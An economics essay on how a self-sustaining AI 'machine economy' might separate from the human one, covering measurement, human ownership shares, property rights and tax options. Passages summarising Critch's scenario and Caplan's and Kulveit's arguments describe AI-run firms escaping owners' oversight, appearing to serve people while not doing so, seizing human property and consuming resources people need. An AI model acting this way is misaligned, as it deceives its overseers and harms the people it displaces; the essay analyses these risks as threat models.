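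Each of these measures can mislead on its own. The share of output sold to people can fall without any drop in sales, as in the two-economy example. A burst of investment in training could be preparation for selling better services later. A real split would show up as several changes together: more machine-made equipment, a growing share of output that never leads to a sale outside the sector, and eventually a fall in the amount people buy.

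Faster GDP growth, however, wouldn't be good evidence of a split. Korinek and McKelvey expect that AI prices might fall more slowly once AI can replace most human work, because buyers would compare them with a person's wage instead of the price of last year's model. The growth in AI output would then begin to appear in ordinary GDP, perhaps suddenly. That could happen even while AI firms were selling more to people than ever.

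Physical measures avoid some of the problems with prices. Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how fast civilisation is using up the resources available to it. A machine economy's energy use would be hard to fake and easy to compare between years, though better chips can do more with the same power. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the AI sector's electricity bill rose fivefold from 2023 to 2025 while its computing capacity rose tenfold. Statisticians would also need to know who supplied the power.

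People's living standards need a separate measure, since a machine economy could boom without improving them. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) propose using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If someone would pay $10,000 to avoid a one in 1,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million. They mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836. His enormous fortune could buy more of what existed then, but nobody had invented a cure.

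Governments collect very little of the information that these measures require. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes what the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) would need for a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures that follows one activity across many industries. BEA has produced one for the marine economy, which accounted for 1.8 per cent of US GDP in 2022. BEA's tables have no category that contains only AI products, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. Trade figures mix AI chips with other chips, and there are no official price indexes for AI.

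Highfill and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with chip makers' financial reports, private market data and new questions in existing surveys. They expect changes to government surveys to take many years to produce usable figures. The US National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 said they had spent money on it, but the foundation hasn't asked consistently since. Even a full satellite account would measure how much AI the country produces, which isn't enough to detect whether a machine economy is separating from the human one. Statisticians would also have to ask AI companies how they divide their computing between research and customers, and whether those customers are people, firms that serve people, or other machine firms.

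## How ownership would connect people to machine growth

People who owned machine firms could grow richer as the firms grew, even if they sold nothing to them. In the two-economy example, people receive a dividend of 1 from the machine firms, and this dividend pays for half of the machine goods they buy.

Hanson expected people to live on their shares and property once wages no longer supported them. In the 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he compared them to today's retirees, who no longer work but keep what they own.

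Even a small investment in machine firms could grow large if the firms grew quickly. Someone with $1,000 in firms that doubled in value every year would have about $1 million after ten years. If they spent 3 per cent of their holding each year, they would still have about $760,000, and by then would be spending roughly $23,000 a year. These figures assume that the shares double in value measured against the goods people buy, rather than the goods machines use.

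The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even a minute share of an astronomically large GDP would be a fortune. Pueyo replied that it might not buy much if growth were concentrated in, say, virtual goods, while food stayed scarce and other uses for land pushed up its price. Suppose the rent on an acre rises in step with total wealth because machine firms want the land too. If people's share of total wealth halves, they can rent only half as many acres, even if their wealth has grown a millionfold. People with a small share can therefore buy plenty of anything machines can make more of, but they can't outbid machine firms for things in fixed supply, such as land.

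### Who starts with a stake

Many people have nothing to invest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held no shares.

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home. A cheap house is a poor investment in an automated economy, because nobody uses it to make robots, chips or energy. Its land isn't worth much either. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so homeowners pay mostly for the building and the neighbourhood.

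Small savers also have trouble buying into the fastest-growing companies, which are often private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. The public finds it hard to judge what a firm's secret technology is worth, so a large investor who can investigate the firm will usually pay more for its shares.

Whole countries could start without a stake in machine growth. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this stops working once machines don't need workers. Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they start with. Owning natural resources would help some countries, but resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income today, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

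People could in principle insure themselves against losing their wages by buying stock in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption but reduces the typical household's share of it. If total consumption tripled while the household's share fell from 60 to 15 per cent, for example, the household would consume a quarter less than before. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy in the model, so owning enough stock in them could make up the loss. But people who depend most on wages generally have the least money to invest.

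### How the human share would change

People can grow richer every year while their share of the machine economy shrinks. This can happen if all wealth earns the same return *r*, people spend a fraction *c* of their wealth each year, and other owners spend nothing. These other owners might be AI systems with property of their own, or firms that no person owns.

Human wealth then grows at the rate *r* − *c*, and everyone else's at *r*. If *e* is the human ownership share, total wealth grows at *r* − *ce*. The share's growth rate is the difference between the growth of human wealth and that of total wealth, which is −*c*(1 − *e*). The share therefore changes at the rate:

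d*e*/d*t* = −*c* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

The return *r* cancels out, so faster growth doesn't make the share fall faster. When *e* is small and *c* is 3 per cent, the share halves in about 23 years (ln 2 / 0.03). If the machine economy doubles every year, human wealth still grows by a factor of 1.94 a year. Over those 23 years, human wealth grows about four-million-fold and total wealth about eight-million-fold.

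| Human share at the start | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 83% |
| 90% | 81% | 67% | 31% |
| 50% | 32% | 18% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |

If people own everything, their share doesn't fall, however much they spend, because there are no other owners. The decay comes entirely from the assumption that other owners reinvest everything. If those owners also spent 3 per cent of their wealth, the human share would stay constant, and if they spent more, it would rise. Anyone trying to prove that the human share must disappear, or that it must survive, therefore has to specify who else owns wealth and what they do with it.

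Spending 3 per cent of wealth is modest, and close to the 2.5 per cent in the two-economy example, where people who own machine firms worth 40 spend a dividend of 1. If the economy doubled every year and people instead spent half their investment income, they would spend about 35 per cent of their wealth annually. Their wealth would then double only every two years, and a small share of total wealth would halve in the same time.

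The same mechanism can work between countries. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, British firms pay foreign owners to use AI technology, and those owners reinvest the money in Britain until they own nearly 70 per cent of its capital. In the American version, the owners live in the country, so foreign ownership stays flat, but domestic inequality is higher. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, is about 0.60 instead of 0.54.

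*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that the income has the same effect on inequality among a country's residents whether it goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI. The two cases could differ later, because foreign owners may eventually spend their money on the country's exports, while an AI system that reinvested everything in machines might never buy anything from people.

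*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how the human share could fall even if people spent nothing. Its main example is the European landowning aristocracy, which owned most capital before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats seemed well placed to finance factories, railways and canals, but most of the gains went to newcomers, many of whom started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Buying a stake in every business would have been hard then, and it still is, because no index fund includes every start-up.

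Suppose human investors start a year with wealth of 100, and it produces another 100. If new AI-owned firms capture 10 of that gain, people end the year with 190 out of 200, and at this rate their share of total wealth halves about every 14 years. If the new firms capture half of the gain, the share halves in less than two and a half years. Unlike the loss from spending, this loss happens faster when the economy grows faster.

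According to the essay, existing owners probably get less than half of the value from new growth today. One group of owners can easily lose its position, as the aristocracy did when industrialists overtook it. But the industrialists were also people, so the human share stayed at 100 per cent. People as a whole would lose their position in this way only if the successful newcomers were firms without human owners.

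### How a legal claim could lose its value

The share equation assumes that owners can spend their wealth whenever they want. But people as a group can get machine goods from their shares only if machine firms pay dividends, buy back shares or hand over the goods directly. If the firms in the two-economy example stopped paying their dividend of 1 and reinvested it, people's wealth would grow faster on paper while their purchases fell from 2 to 1.

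Issuing new shares can also reduce the value of what people own, though a smaller percentage stake is not always a loss. Suppose people own all the machine firms, which are worth 40. If the firms sell new shares to an AI-owned company at the fair price of 10, people own 80 per cent of firms now worth 50, so they still have 40. If the firms instead use the same number of new shares to pay their software managers, and are still worth 40, people have 80 per cent of 40, or 32.

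Firms can also own each other. Suppose firms A and B each own 90 per cent of the other, people own the remaining 10 per cent of each, and each firm earns a profit of 1. If the firms pay out everything they earn and receive, dividends go back and forth between them, and a tenth of each payout goes to people. People eventually receive the whole 2, as they would if they owned both firms outright, although they hold only 10 per cent of the shares.

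The arrangement becomes much worse for people if the firms hold money back. If each firm pays out only half of what it earns and receives, people get 0.18, compared with 1 if they owned both firms directly. If each firm owned all of the other, people would have no claim.

Circular ownership also takes voting control away from people. With 10 per cent of the shares, they couldn't outvote the managers of A and B, who would control the rest. Many countries' company laws prevent this by barring a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, or from holding them at all. These rules would need to keep working across long chains of firms in different countries, even when some of those firms might be created and dissolved within minutes.

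### Whether machines would respect human property

Even a perfect legal claim is worthless if someone takes the property. Hanson is optimistic because working people today could kill retirees and take their belongings but don't, in part to avoid threatening the institutions everyone else relies on. Machines that used the same courts, banks and contracts as people might hold back for the same reason.

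The comparison with retirees has a weakness. Workers have personal reasons to protect pensions, since they expect to grow old and many have retired parents, but a machine will never become a retired human. Hanson's emulations would at least remember being human, while other kinds of AI might lack even that connection.

In a 2016 exchange with Hanson on Econlib, Caplan objected that fast minds would have far more opportunities to change their policy. Emulations could experience thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculated that even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40 per cent, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

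Caplan's calculation treats each generation's decision as independent. If a society had respected human property for 50 generations, its laws and habits might make the next generation less likely to stop respecting it. But in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argues that the risk would probably rise, because emulations would soon develop a separate identity and have few social ties to people. He thinks conflict is especially likely because people would own most of the wealth but be heavily outnumbered and contribute nothing.

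People who owned a small share of all wealth might be safer from seizure than people who owned nearly everything, because the other owners would have less to gain. In an economy that doubles every year, seizing 1 per cent of all wealth would give the other owners only as much as they could gain from about five days of growth, while seizing half would give them as much as a full year of growth. A small share might still be at risk if it included something machines badly wanted, such as most of the land.

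Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* proposes letting AI systems own property so that they have something to lose. An AI that owned property would want stable rules, because if seizing property became normal, its own might be taken next. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, uses game theory to argue that under present law, humans and AI systems might each do best by attacking, whatever the other side did. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, the two sides could gain from many small deals and would both lose by fighting.

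Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Dos Capital* raises two problems with this. AI systems that could own property would end up with nearly all of it, even if they respected what people had. They might also agree to take human property while still respecting each other's, as powerful groups have often taken property from weaker ones. Assadi's argument works best when nobody can tell who the next victim would be. But humans and AI systems are easy to tell apart, so AI owners could seize human property without much fear for their own.

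Property rights for AI might still make conflict less likely, but they would also make AIs owners, which lowers the human share in the equation. Whether the tradeoff is worth it depends on how large the risk of conflict would be without those rights, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Title and control

A company's owners can't always direct it. A company's managers know far more about it than its shareholders do, and an investor with small stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them. This gap would be wider in machine firms, because their managers could act faster and understand more than people.

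In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines how owners might lose control of their companies while keeping their shares. Companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends decisions, and those without it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, forming a self-sufficient "production web". They replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow.

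Governments can no longer trace where the money goes. The companies still have boards, but board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them satisfied. Because the companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, nobody can easily prove in court that they are doing harm. Later, the companies no longer need to keep people satisfied, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

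In another version of the story, governments demand detailed reports and banks become automated enough to keep up. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Critch uses the different versions to argue that competitive pressure can produce the same result whichever company or country acts first.

Competition might not be strong enough to quickly eliminate companies that pay their shareholders. A company could pay its shareholders and still be as productive as its rivals. If it paid out 3 per cent of its wealth each year while they reinvested everything, it would take 23 years to fall to half their size.

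Having people check a company's software could cost the company much more than paying dividends, because people are slow. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman expects companies run entirely by AI to drive out those that rely on people for decisions. A board might therefore let its software act without approval. That would be harmless if the software still did what the owners wanted and paid them when they asked. Critch's story also requires the software's goals to differ from the owners', so it depends on a failure to design trustworthy AI at least as much as on competition.

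*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that owners could lose influence without any single dramatic failure. It notes that wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. The economy serves people fairly well largely because it relies on their labour and spending. If it stopped relying on them, fewer economic decisions would depend on what people want.

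In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, as the share equation describes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because supply chains for human goods become too unprofitable to maintain. The first could lead to the second if people's share of wealth kept falling while the price of land rose with total wealth.

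Politics might not protect the owners either. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, suggesting that people might keep political power through their ability to cause destruction, even if they were no longer needed for production. In a reply that *Dos Capital* discusses, Kulveit doubts this because people's share of the capacity for violence would shrink as well. This objection seems serious, since a state with robot soldiers could probably control an angry population more easily than today's states can.

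### Would a few people own everything?

Trammell and Patel focus mainly on how wealth would be distributed among people. Their essay revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep rising because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when extra capital usually raised wages and reduced the return on capital, because additional tools are less useful without more workers to use them. But if machines can do all the work, new capital no longer needs workers, and this limit on inequality disappears.

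If everyone then faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, Trammell and Patel expect the income Gini coefficient to settle at a high level, such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people saved more than others, inequality would keep growing. The share equation also applies here, with cautious families replacing AI owners. If one family spent 3 per cent of its wealth each year and another spent nothing, the first family's wealth would halve relative to the second's every 23 years.

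They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved most, took the right amount of risk and restricted what their heirs could do with the wealth. New companies have often created new fortunes, but they would stop doing so if the entrepreneurs were machines that somebody owned.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that labour's share of income could fall a long way without reaching zero. As firms add machines, the return on each one may fall until it no longer covers wear, obsolescence and the 3 to 5 per cent a year that savers want in exchange for delaying their spending. Capital's share of income might then rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop there. Fast progress could make returns fall short sooner, because new AI models quickly make old equipment obsolete.

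This is a good objection to treating full automation as imminent, since many people could live on wages for a long time. It matters less for a machine economy that doubles every year, because the return on capital there is far above what savers require, even after replacing worn-out machines. A shortage of land or energy could eventually lower the return, but capital could have grown many thousandfold by then.

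*Dos Capital* accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but disagrees with them about how much it matters. Mowshowitz sees nothing terrible about someone else owning a galaxy if everyone is rich and safe, except that great wealth can buy political power. He is far more worried that people might not own the capital at all. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to waving an index card at the sea.

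This second criticism matters more for the scenario, because the human share could be shrinking towards zero even if Trammell and Patel are entirely right about who would inherit it.

### Ways to spread ownership

The best-known examples of widespread ownership come from oil. Norway puts the state's oil income into a fund that is now worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for every Norwegian. The fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and more than half of its value has come from investment returns. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund each year, the fund's expected return after inflation.

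Alaska has saved part of its oil royalties in a permanent fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the state budget, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans own the fund together, but politicians decide the size of the dividend each year. It was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

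Both funds show that a government can turn temporary income into lasting ownership, but not that it could keep up with machine owners who spend less, because the other investors in today's markets spend money too. If a public fund owned 10 per cent of a machine economy and followed Norway's 3 per cent rule while everyone else reinvested everything, its share would fall to about 5 per cent after 25 years.

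The fund could keep its share constant by receiving new shares each year. The other owners would have to give up a fraction *ce* of their wealth each year, here 3 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.3 per cent. That is tiny compared with a return of 100 per cent, so the difficulty would be getting machine owners to hand over the shares at all.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes a Public Automation Wealth Fund, which would invest part of the gains from automation and pay citizens a dividend. A ledger would divide the value of each task among labour, software, robots, data and capital, without treating software as a legal person. The fund is more practical than the ledger. When a job requires a robot, its software and a human supervisor, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit among them. A fund that held shares in every machine firm would not require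 that division.

Governments can also take stakes in particular companies. In August 2025, the US government acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in exchange for subsidies it had already awarded. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it gained a claim on profits but little control. A stake in one company is a risky way to share in machine growth, because most of the growth may happen elsewhere.

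Another approach is to give capital to individuals. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, argue for giving everyone an ownership stake in AI, since wages may become a less effective way to share prosperity. Trammell and Patel suggest a "baby bonus" as part of a system that subsidises small inheritances. In 2025, the United States passed a modest version, which gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 to invest in an index fund.

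Such grants would be worth much more if people received them early. If machine firms doubled in value every year, $1,000 invested three years late would buy a stake only one-eighth as large. An index fund of listed companies would miss any machine firms that stayed private. Trammell and Patel therefore propose making it easier for companies to go public and for banks to invest small savers' deposits in the assets that large investors buy.

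Individuals can also sell or spend what they receive, which would be a much more serious mistake when nobody could earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel suggest that the law might need to limit how much people spend each year. They also consider a minimum rate of spending for the rich, so that the wealth of those who save the most doesn't outgrow everyone else's. The minimum would slow the decline in the human share only if it also applied to firms and AI systems. But a machine firm could probably meet it with purchases that were really investments, such as robots or research.

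A company can also make a windfall commitment, a promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. For example, it might promise half of any profit above $1 trillion a year. If it earned $3 trillion in a year, it would give away $1 trillion, whether or not it paid its shareholders a dividend. Companies might agree to this now because they think such profits are unlikely. The promise would give the public no votes, though, and courts would have to enforce it against a company that had become richer than most countries. It also wouldn't bind a newer company that hadn't made one.

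## How taxation would connect the two economies

If a government taxed machine firms, people who own no shares in the firms could still receive part of their output. In the two-economy example, the machine firms pay no tax. If a government collected 4 from them and gave it to people who spent it on machine goods, people could buy 6 a year instead of 2, and the firms would install new machines worth 15 instead of 19.

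### What existing taxes would miss

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion (reported in *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

The machine firms in the example pay no wages, so taxes on labour would raise nothing from them. A 20 per cent sales tax would raise 0.4 on the 2 they sell to people, but the buyers would bear it unless the firms cut their prices. The sales tax wouldn't apply to the firms' trade with each other, and a value-added tax would raise no net revenue from that trade, because businesses can reclaim the tax they pay on their purchases.

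The machine firms' profit of 20 looks like a better target for taxation. At the US corporate rate of 21 per cent, it would yield 4.2. But US law lets firms deduct the cost of most new equipment immediately. If the machine firms deducted the full cost of their new machines, which is 19, their taxable profit would be 1 and the tax 0.21, or about 1 per cent of their value added. If they could deduct only the 6 in value that their machines lose through wear, they would pay 2.94.

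An immediate deduction only postpones the tax, since a firm that has deducted a robot's full cost can't deduct its depreciation later. But a firm that doubles its investment every year can keep postponing the tax for as long as it grows. Ramzanali cites estimates that the effective federal tax rate is 7.9 per cent for Alphabet, 3.6 for Meta, 2.4 for Microsoft and 1.4 for Amazon, and attributes part of the AI boom's funding to tax breaks such as this one.

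In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood divide the problem into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what they make. Wage taxes then fade however high the rate. In their model, the most that wage taxes can raise, as a share of total output, is:

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is labour's share of income, and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour earns 60 per cent of income, but less than 5 per cent when labour earns 5 per cent.

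Korinek and Lockwood would replace wage taxes mainly with taxes on consumption, which don't discourage saving and also reach people who live off their wealth. A 25 per cent sales tax is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. They estimate that raising all of today's US tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

A consumption tax works only if the owners of machines spend their profits on themselves. In the example, it could move money from people who own machine firms to people who don't, but it couldn't tax the 19 that the firms reinvest. This is the situation in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, where AI systems use most of what they produce and governments have to tax machine capital directly.

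### Profits and wealth

The corporate income tax could be a starting point for the second stage because it already applies to legal entities rather than people. A government would need to end the immediate deduction for investment and limit the deduction for interest.

Economists usually advise against taxing capital income because a tax on the normal return, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, discourages investment, while a tax on rent, which is any return above that minimum, does not. Korinek and Lockwood show that, in their first-stage model, replacing a tax on capital income with a higher consumption tax can leave everyone at least as well off. This isn't possible if the capital belongs to an AI system that buys nothing a consumption tax covers.

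Norway takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits but bears roughly the same share of their investment costs through deductions and refunds, so most projects that are worthwhile before tax are still worthwhile after it. The system raises a lot of money because the companies eventually sell their oil and pay their owners, whereas a machine firm that reinvested everything would owe nothing under the same rules.

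Firms can also avoid a profit tax by shifting profit to a country with lower taxes. A robot factory might pay a large licence fee to a related company there for the design of its robots. Tax authorities try to check such fees against what unrelated firms would charge, but an AI-made design that nobody else uses has no market price.

A wealth tax would apply to the firms' value, whatever profit they declared. At 4 per cent, it would raise 1.6 from the machine firms in the example, which are worth 40. The main difficulty is valuing firms that have no listed shares, trade only with each other and perhaps use their own currency. Officials would also have to avoid counting the same machines twice when firms own each other.

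Firms could pay a wealth tax in newly issued shares. This would take no machines out of production, so it wouldn't directly slow growth until the government spent the dividends or sold the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax like this in June 2026. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, it would apply once to AI businesses, including data centres and advanced robotics, with gross receipts above $200 million. The companies would give half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund.

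Each year the fund could spend 5 per cent of its stock's average market value, but it couldn't sell any of the stock, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The money would come from dividends. If the fund owned half the machine firms in the example, its stake would be worth 20 and it could spend 1, but its dividends would be only 0.5. To spend the full 1, it would have to use its votes to make the firms pay out more.

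Korinek and Lockwood point out that an unexpected one-off tax on wealth doesn't affect decisions that investors have already made. But investors who expect the government to repeat the tax will invest less, and a promise not to repeat it is hard to believe.

### Computing power and AI output

A compute tax would apply to AI chips or the data centres that house them. Chips are physical, and few companies make the advanced ones, so they are easier to track than profits. Korinek and Lockwood treat a compute tax as a tax on capital, which discourages investment, and recommend it mainly for the second stage.

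Firms could reduce the tax they owe by using computing more efficiently, so AI output could grow much faster than the number of chips. The tax would also not cover mines, steel mills and construction machines, which make up far more of the capital in Binder's estimates than chips do.

Taxing robots as well would cover more of that capital, but the law would have to define a robot. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked a Bloomberg Government reporter, "What counts as one robot?" A fixed tax per robot would lead firms to build one large machine instead of ten small ones.

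A token tax applies to what AI produces. Tokens are the fragments of text or other data that a model processes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. In August 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The bill would charge large AI companies 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, Fortune, 2026). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent.

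A tax on value is much more workable than a fixed charge per token. With AI prices falling by about 97 per cent a year, a fixed charge that began at a tenth of the price would be more than three times the price a year later. Companies could also reduce what they owe by changing how their models divide text, so that each token covers more of it.

Other units have similar problems. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax digital advertising, AI usage and the excess profits of AI firms (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). The columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) criticised the Act's unit of "computational processing", defined as 10 kilobytes of data. By that measure, a ten-page mathematical proof in plain text would count as about three units and a ten-megabyte video clip as a thousand.

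Whether a token tax slows growth depends on who buys the tokens. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing only final purchases, such as a person's chatbot subscription, during the first stage. If firms also pay tax on the AI they use in production, the cost builds up along the supply chain, and firms may choose worse methods to avoid it. But a tax on final purchases alone would raise almost nothing from the machine firms in the example.

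Taxing all sales would raise more, but firms could avoid it by merging. If the machine firms bought all their inputs and new machines from each other, a 2 per cent tax on their total output of 81 would raise 1.62. If they merged into one company, its only sales would be the 2 it sold to people, and the tax would raise 0.04. The House bill's rule about affiliated companies would limit this avoidance, provided the businesses remained legally separate.

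A machine firm could also run its own AI. According to Casar's press release, the House bill would tax companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download, but only if they use them to reduce workforce costs. A new machine firm that had never employed anyone might owe nothing.

### Land and energy

Machine firms need land, minerals and sunlight, and they can't make more of them. Korinek and Lockwood recommend that, as labour's share of income falls, governments tax the income from such resources more heavily, including land, radio frequencies and satellite orbits. A tax on the value of bare land doesn't slow growth, because the same land is available whatever the tax rate, and owners can't move it to another country.

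Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income today, so even a very high tax on them would replace only part of what governments collect from wages. The tax base would grow if machine firms bid up the price of land. Taxing mineral deposits heavily could slow growth somewhat, because companies will search for fewer new ones if the government takes most of the profit.

A government could collect some of this income by auctioning leases. If several machine firms want the same sunny desert for solar panels, each can bid up to the extra profit it expects to make there. The government then doesn't need to audit the winner's accounts. The method fails if the bidders collude, or if they all belong to one company.

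Electricity use is easier to measure than land value because utilities already meter it. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026). H.R. 10102, a House bill listed in the Congressional Record, would create a federal version.

Faivre and Cen point out that electricity for AI is hard to separate from electricity for other computing, such as running a search engine whose results later help train a model. A machine firm could also generate its own power, which no utility would meter. Unlike a land tax, an electricity tax discourages firms from building power plants, which are already the tightest physical limit on growth in Binder's calculations. A land tax is therefore better if the aim is to raise money without slowing growth.

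### A charge at the boundary

A government could instead tax whatever crosses between the two economies, much as a country taxes imports. It would then not need to observe activity inside the machine economy. But in the example only 3 crosses in trade, so a 20 per cent charge would raise at most 0.6. The charge would also discourage trade. If machine firms stopped selling to people, the government would collect nothing on those sales and people would lose the goods.

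The charge could raise much more while machine firms depended on something that only people could supply. The AI sector currently gets all its chips from the human economy, and Ramzanali's list includes tariffs and export fees on chips. If the inputs worth 1 in the two-economy example were essential, machine firms might pay several times that amount for them. But a high charge would also give the firms a strong reason to learn to make the inputs themselves, which could speed up the separation the charge was meant to prevent.

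### Revenue now or later

Taxes that take resources out of reinvestment reduce the amount available to tax in later years. Suppose machine output starts at 1 and would double every year without a tax. A government takes a fraction *t* of each year's output, and firms reinvest the rest. Output then grows by a factor of 2(1 − *t*) a year, and revenue in year *n* is:

*R* = *t* × (2(1 − *t*))ⁿ

| Tax rate | Revenue in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
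|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 8,576 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.9 | 35.7 | 12,748 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 251 |
| **Best constant rate for that year** | **50%** | **17%** | **9%** | **5%** |

In year 10, a 30 per cent tax raises slightly less than a 1 per cent tax, because the economy has grown 29-fold under the higher rate and 926-fold under the lower one. The constant rate that raises the most in year *n* is 1/(*n* + 1). At that rate, the gain from taking a slightly larger share exactly offsets the loss from *n* years of slower growth.

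These figures assume that output rises in proportion to the number of machines, that nobody avoids the tax, and that people consume the revenue instead of investing it in more machines. If scarce land or energy already limited growth, extra machines would add less to output, and a higher tax would reduce future revenue by less. "Output" here includes replacements for worn-out machines and used-up materials, which make up half of the total in the steel-and-robot example. A 9 per cent tax on output in that example therefore raises the same amount as an 18 per cent tax on profit.

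A government that cared only about year 10 could do better than a constant rate by taxing nothing for nine years and then taking 30 per cent, which would raise 307. But people would get nothing for those nine years, and many might have lost their wages in year 1.

Korinek and Lockwood take every year into account, comparing taxing AI capital to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their basic model, doubling someone's consumption is worth the same to them however rich they are. The best tax rate is then 1 − *β*, where *β* is how much people value satisfaction next year relative to this year. The usual estimate for *β* is about 0.96, which gives a rate of 4 per cent.

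In the basic model, this rate doesn't depend on how fast the machine economy grows, because two effects cancel out. With faster growth, each machine left untaxed will provide more later, but people will also be richer by then and have less need for the extra output. The rate applies to all the capital that an AI owner has after a year's growth and its own spending, so it resembles a wealth tax. If the capital doubles in a year, 4 per cent of the total is equivalent to 8 per cent of the profit.

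If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the best rate is higher. With a standard figure for this, Korinek and Lockwood's formula becomes:

rate = 1 − √(0.96/*g*)

Here *g* is the factor by which capital would grow each year without the tax. The paper gives a rate of about 11 per cent for growth of 20 per cent a year. The same formula gives 31 per cent for an economy that doubles every year. At that tax rate, machine capital would still double about every two years, and people would receive much more at the start.

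The choice between 4 and 31 per cent therefore depends heavily on how much people would give up now to be far richer later. Both rates assume that the AI owner always pays the tax. If machine firms might become impossible to tax, a government has a reason to tax them more while it can.

### Collecting the tax

Companies can move computing much more easily than factories. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to move computation abroad. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens where customers use them instead of where the data centre is. This could work well for sales to people, who can't easily move to avoid a tax on their chatbot. It would work less well when the customer is another machine firm, which could also move.

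Countries with low taxes would gain a larger share of the machine economy even if no firm moved. Suppose 1 per cent of the machine economy is in a country without taxes, where it doubles every year, and the rest is in countries that take a fraction of output. The untaxed country will have half the machine economy after about 44 years if that fraction is 10 per cent, but after only about 13 years if it is 30 per cent. Countries could therefore keep a moderate tax despite some competition, as long as firms didn't relocate to escape it.

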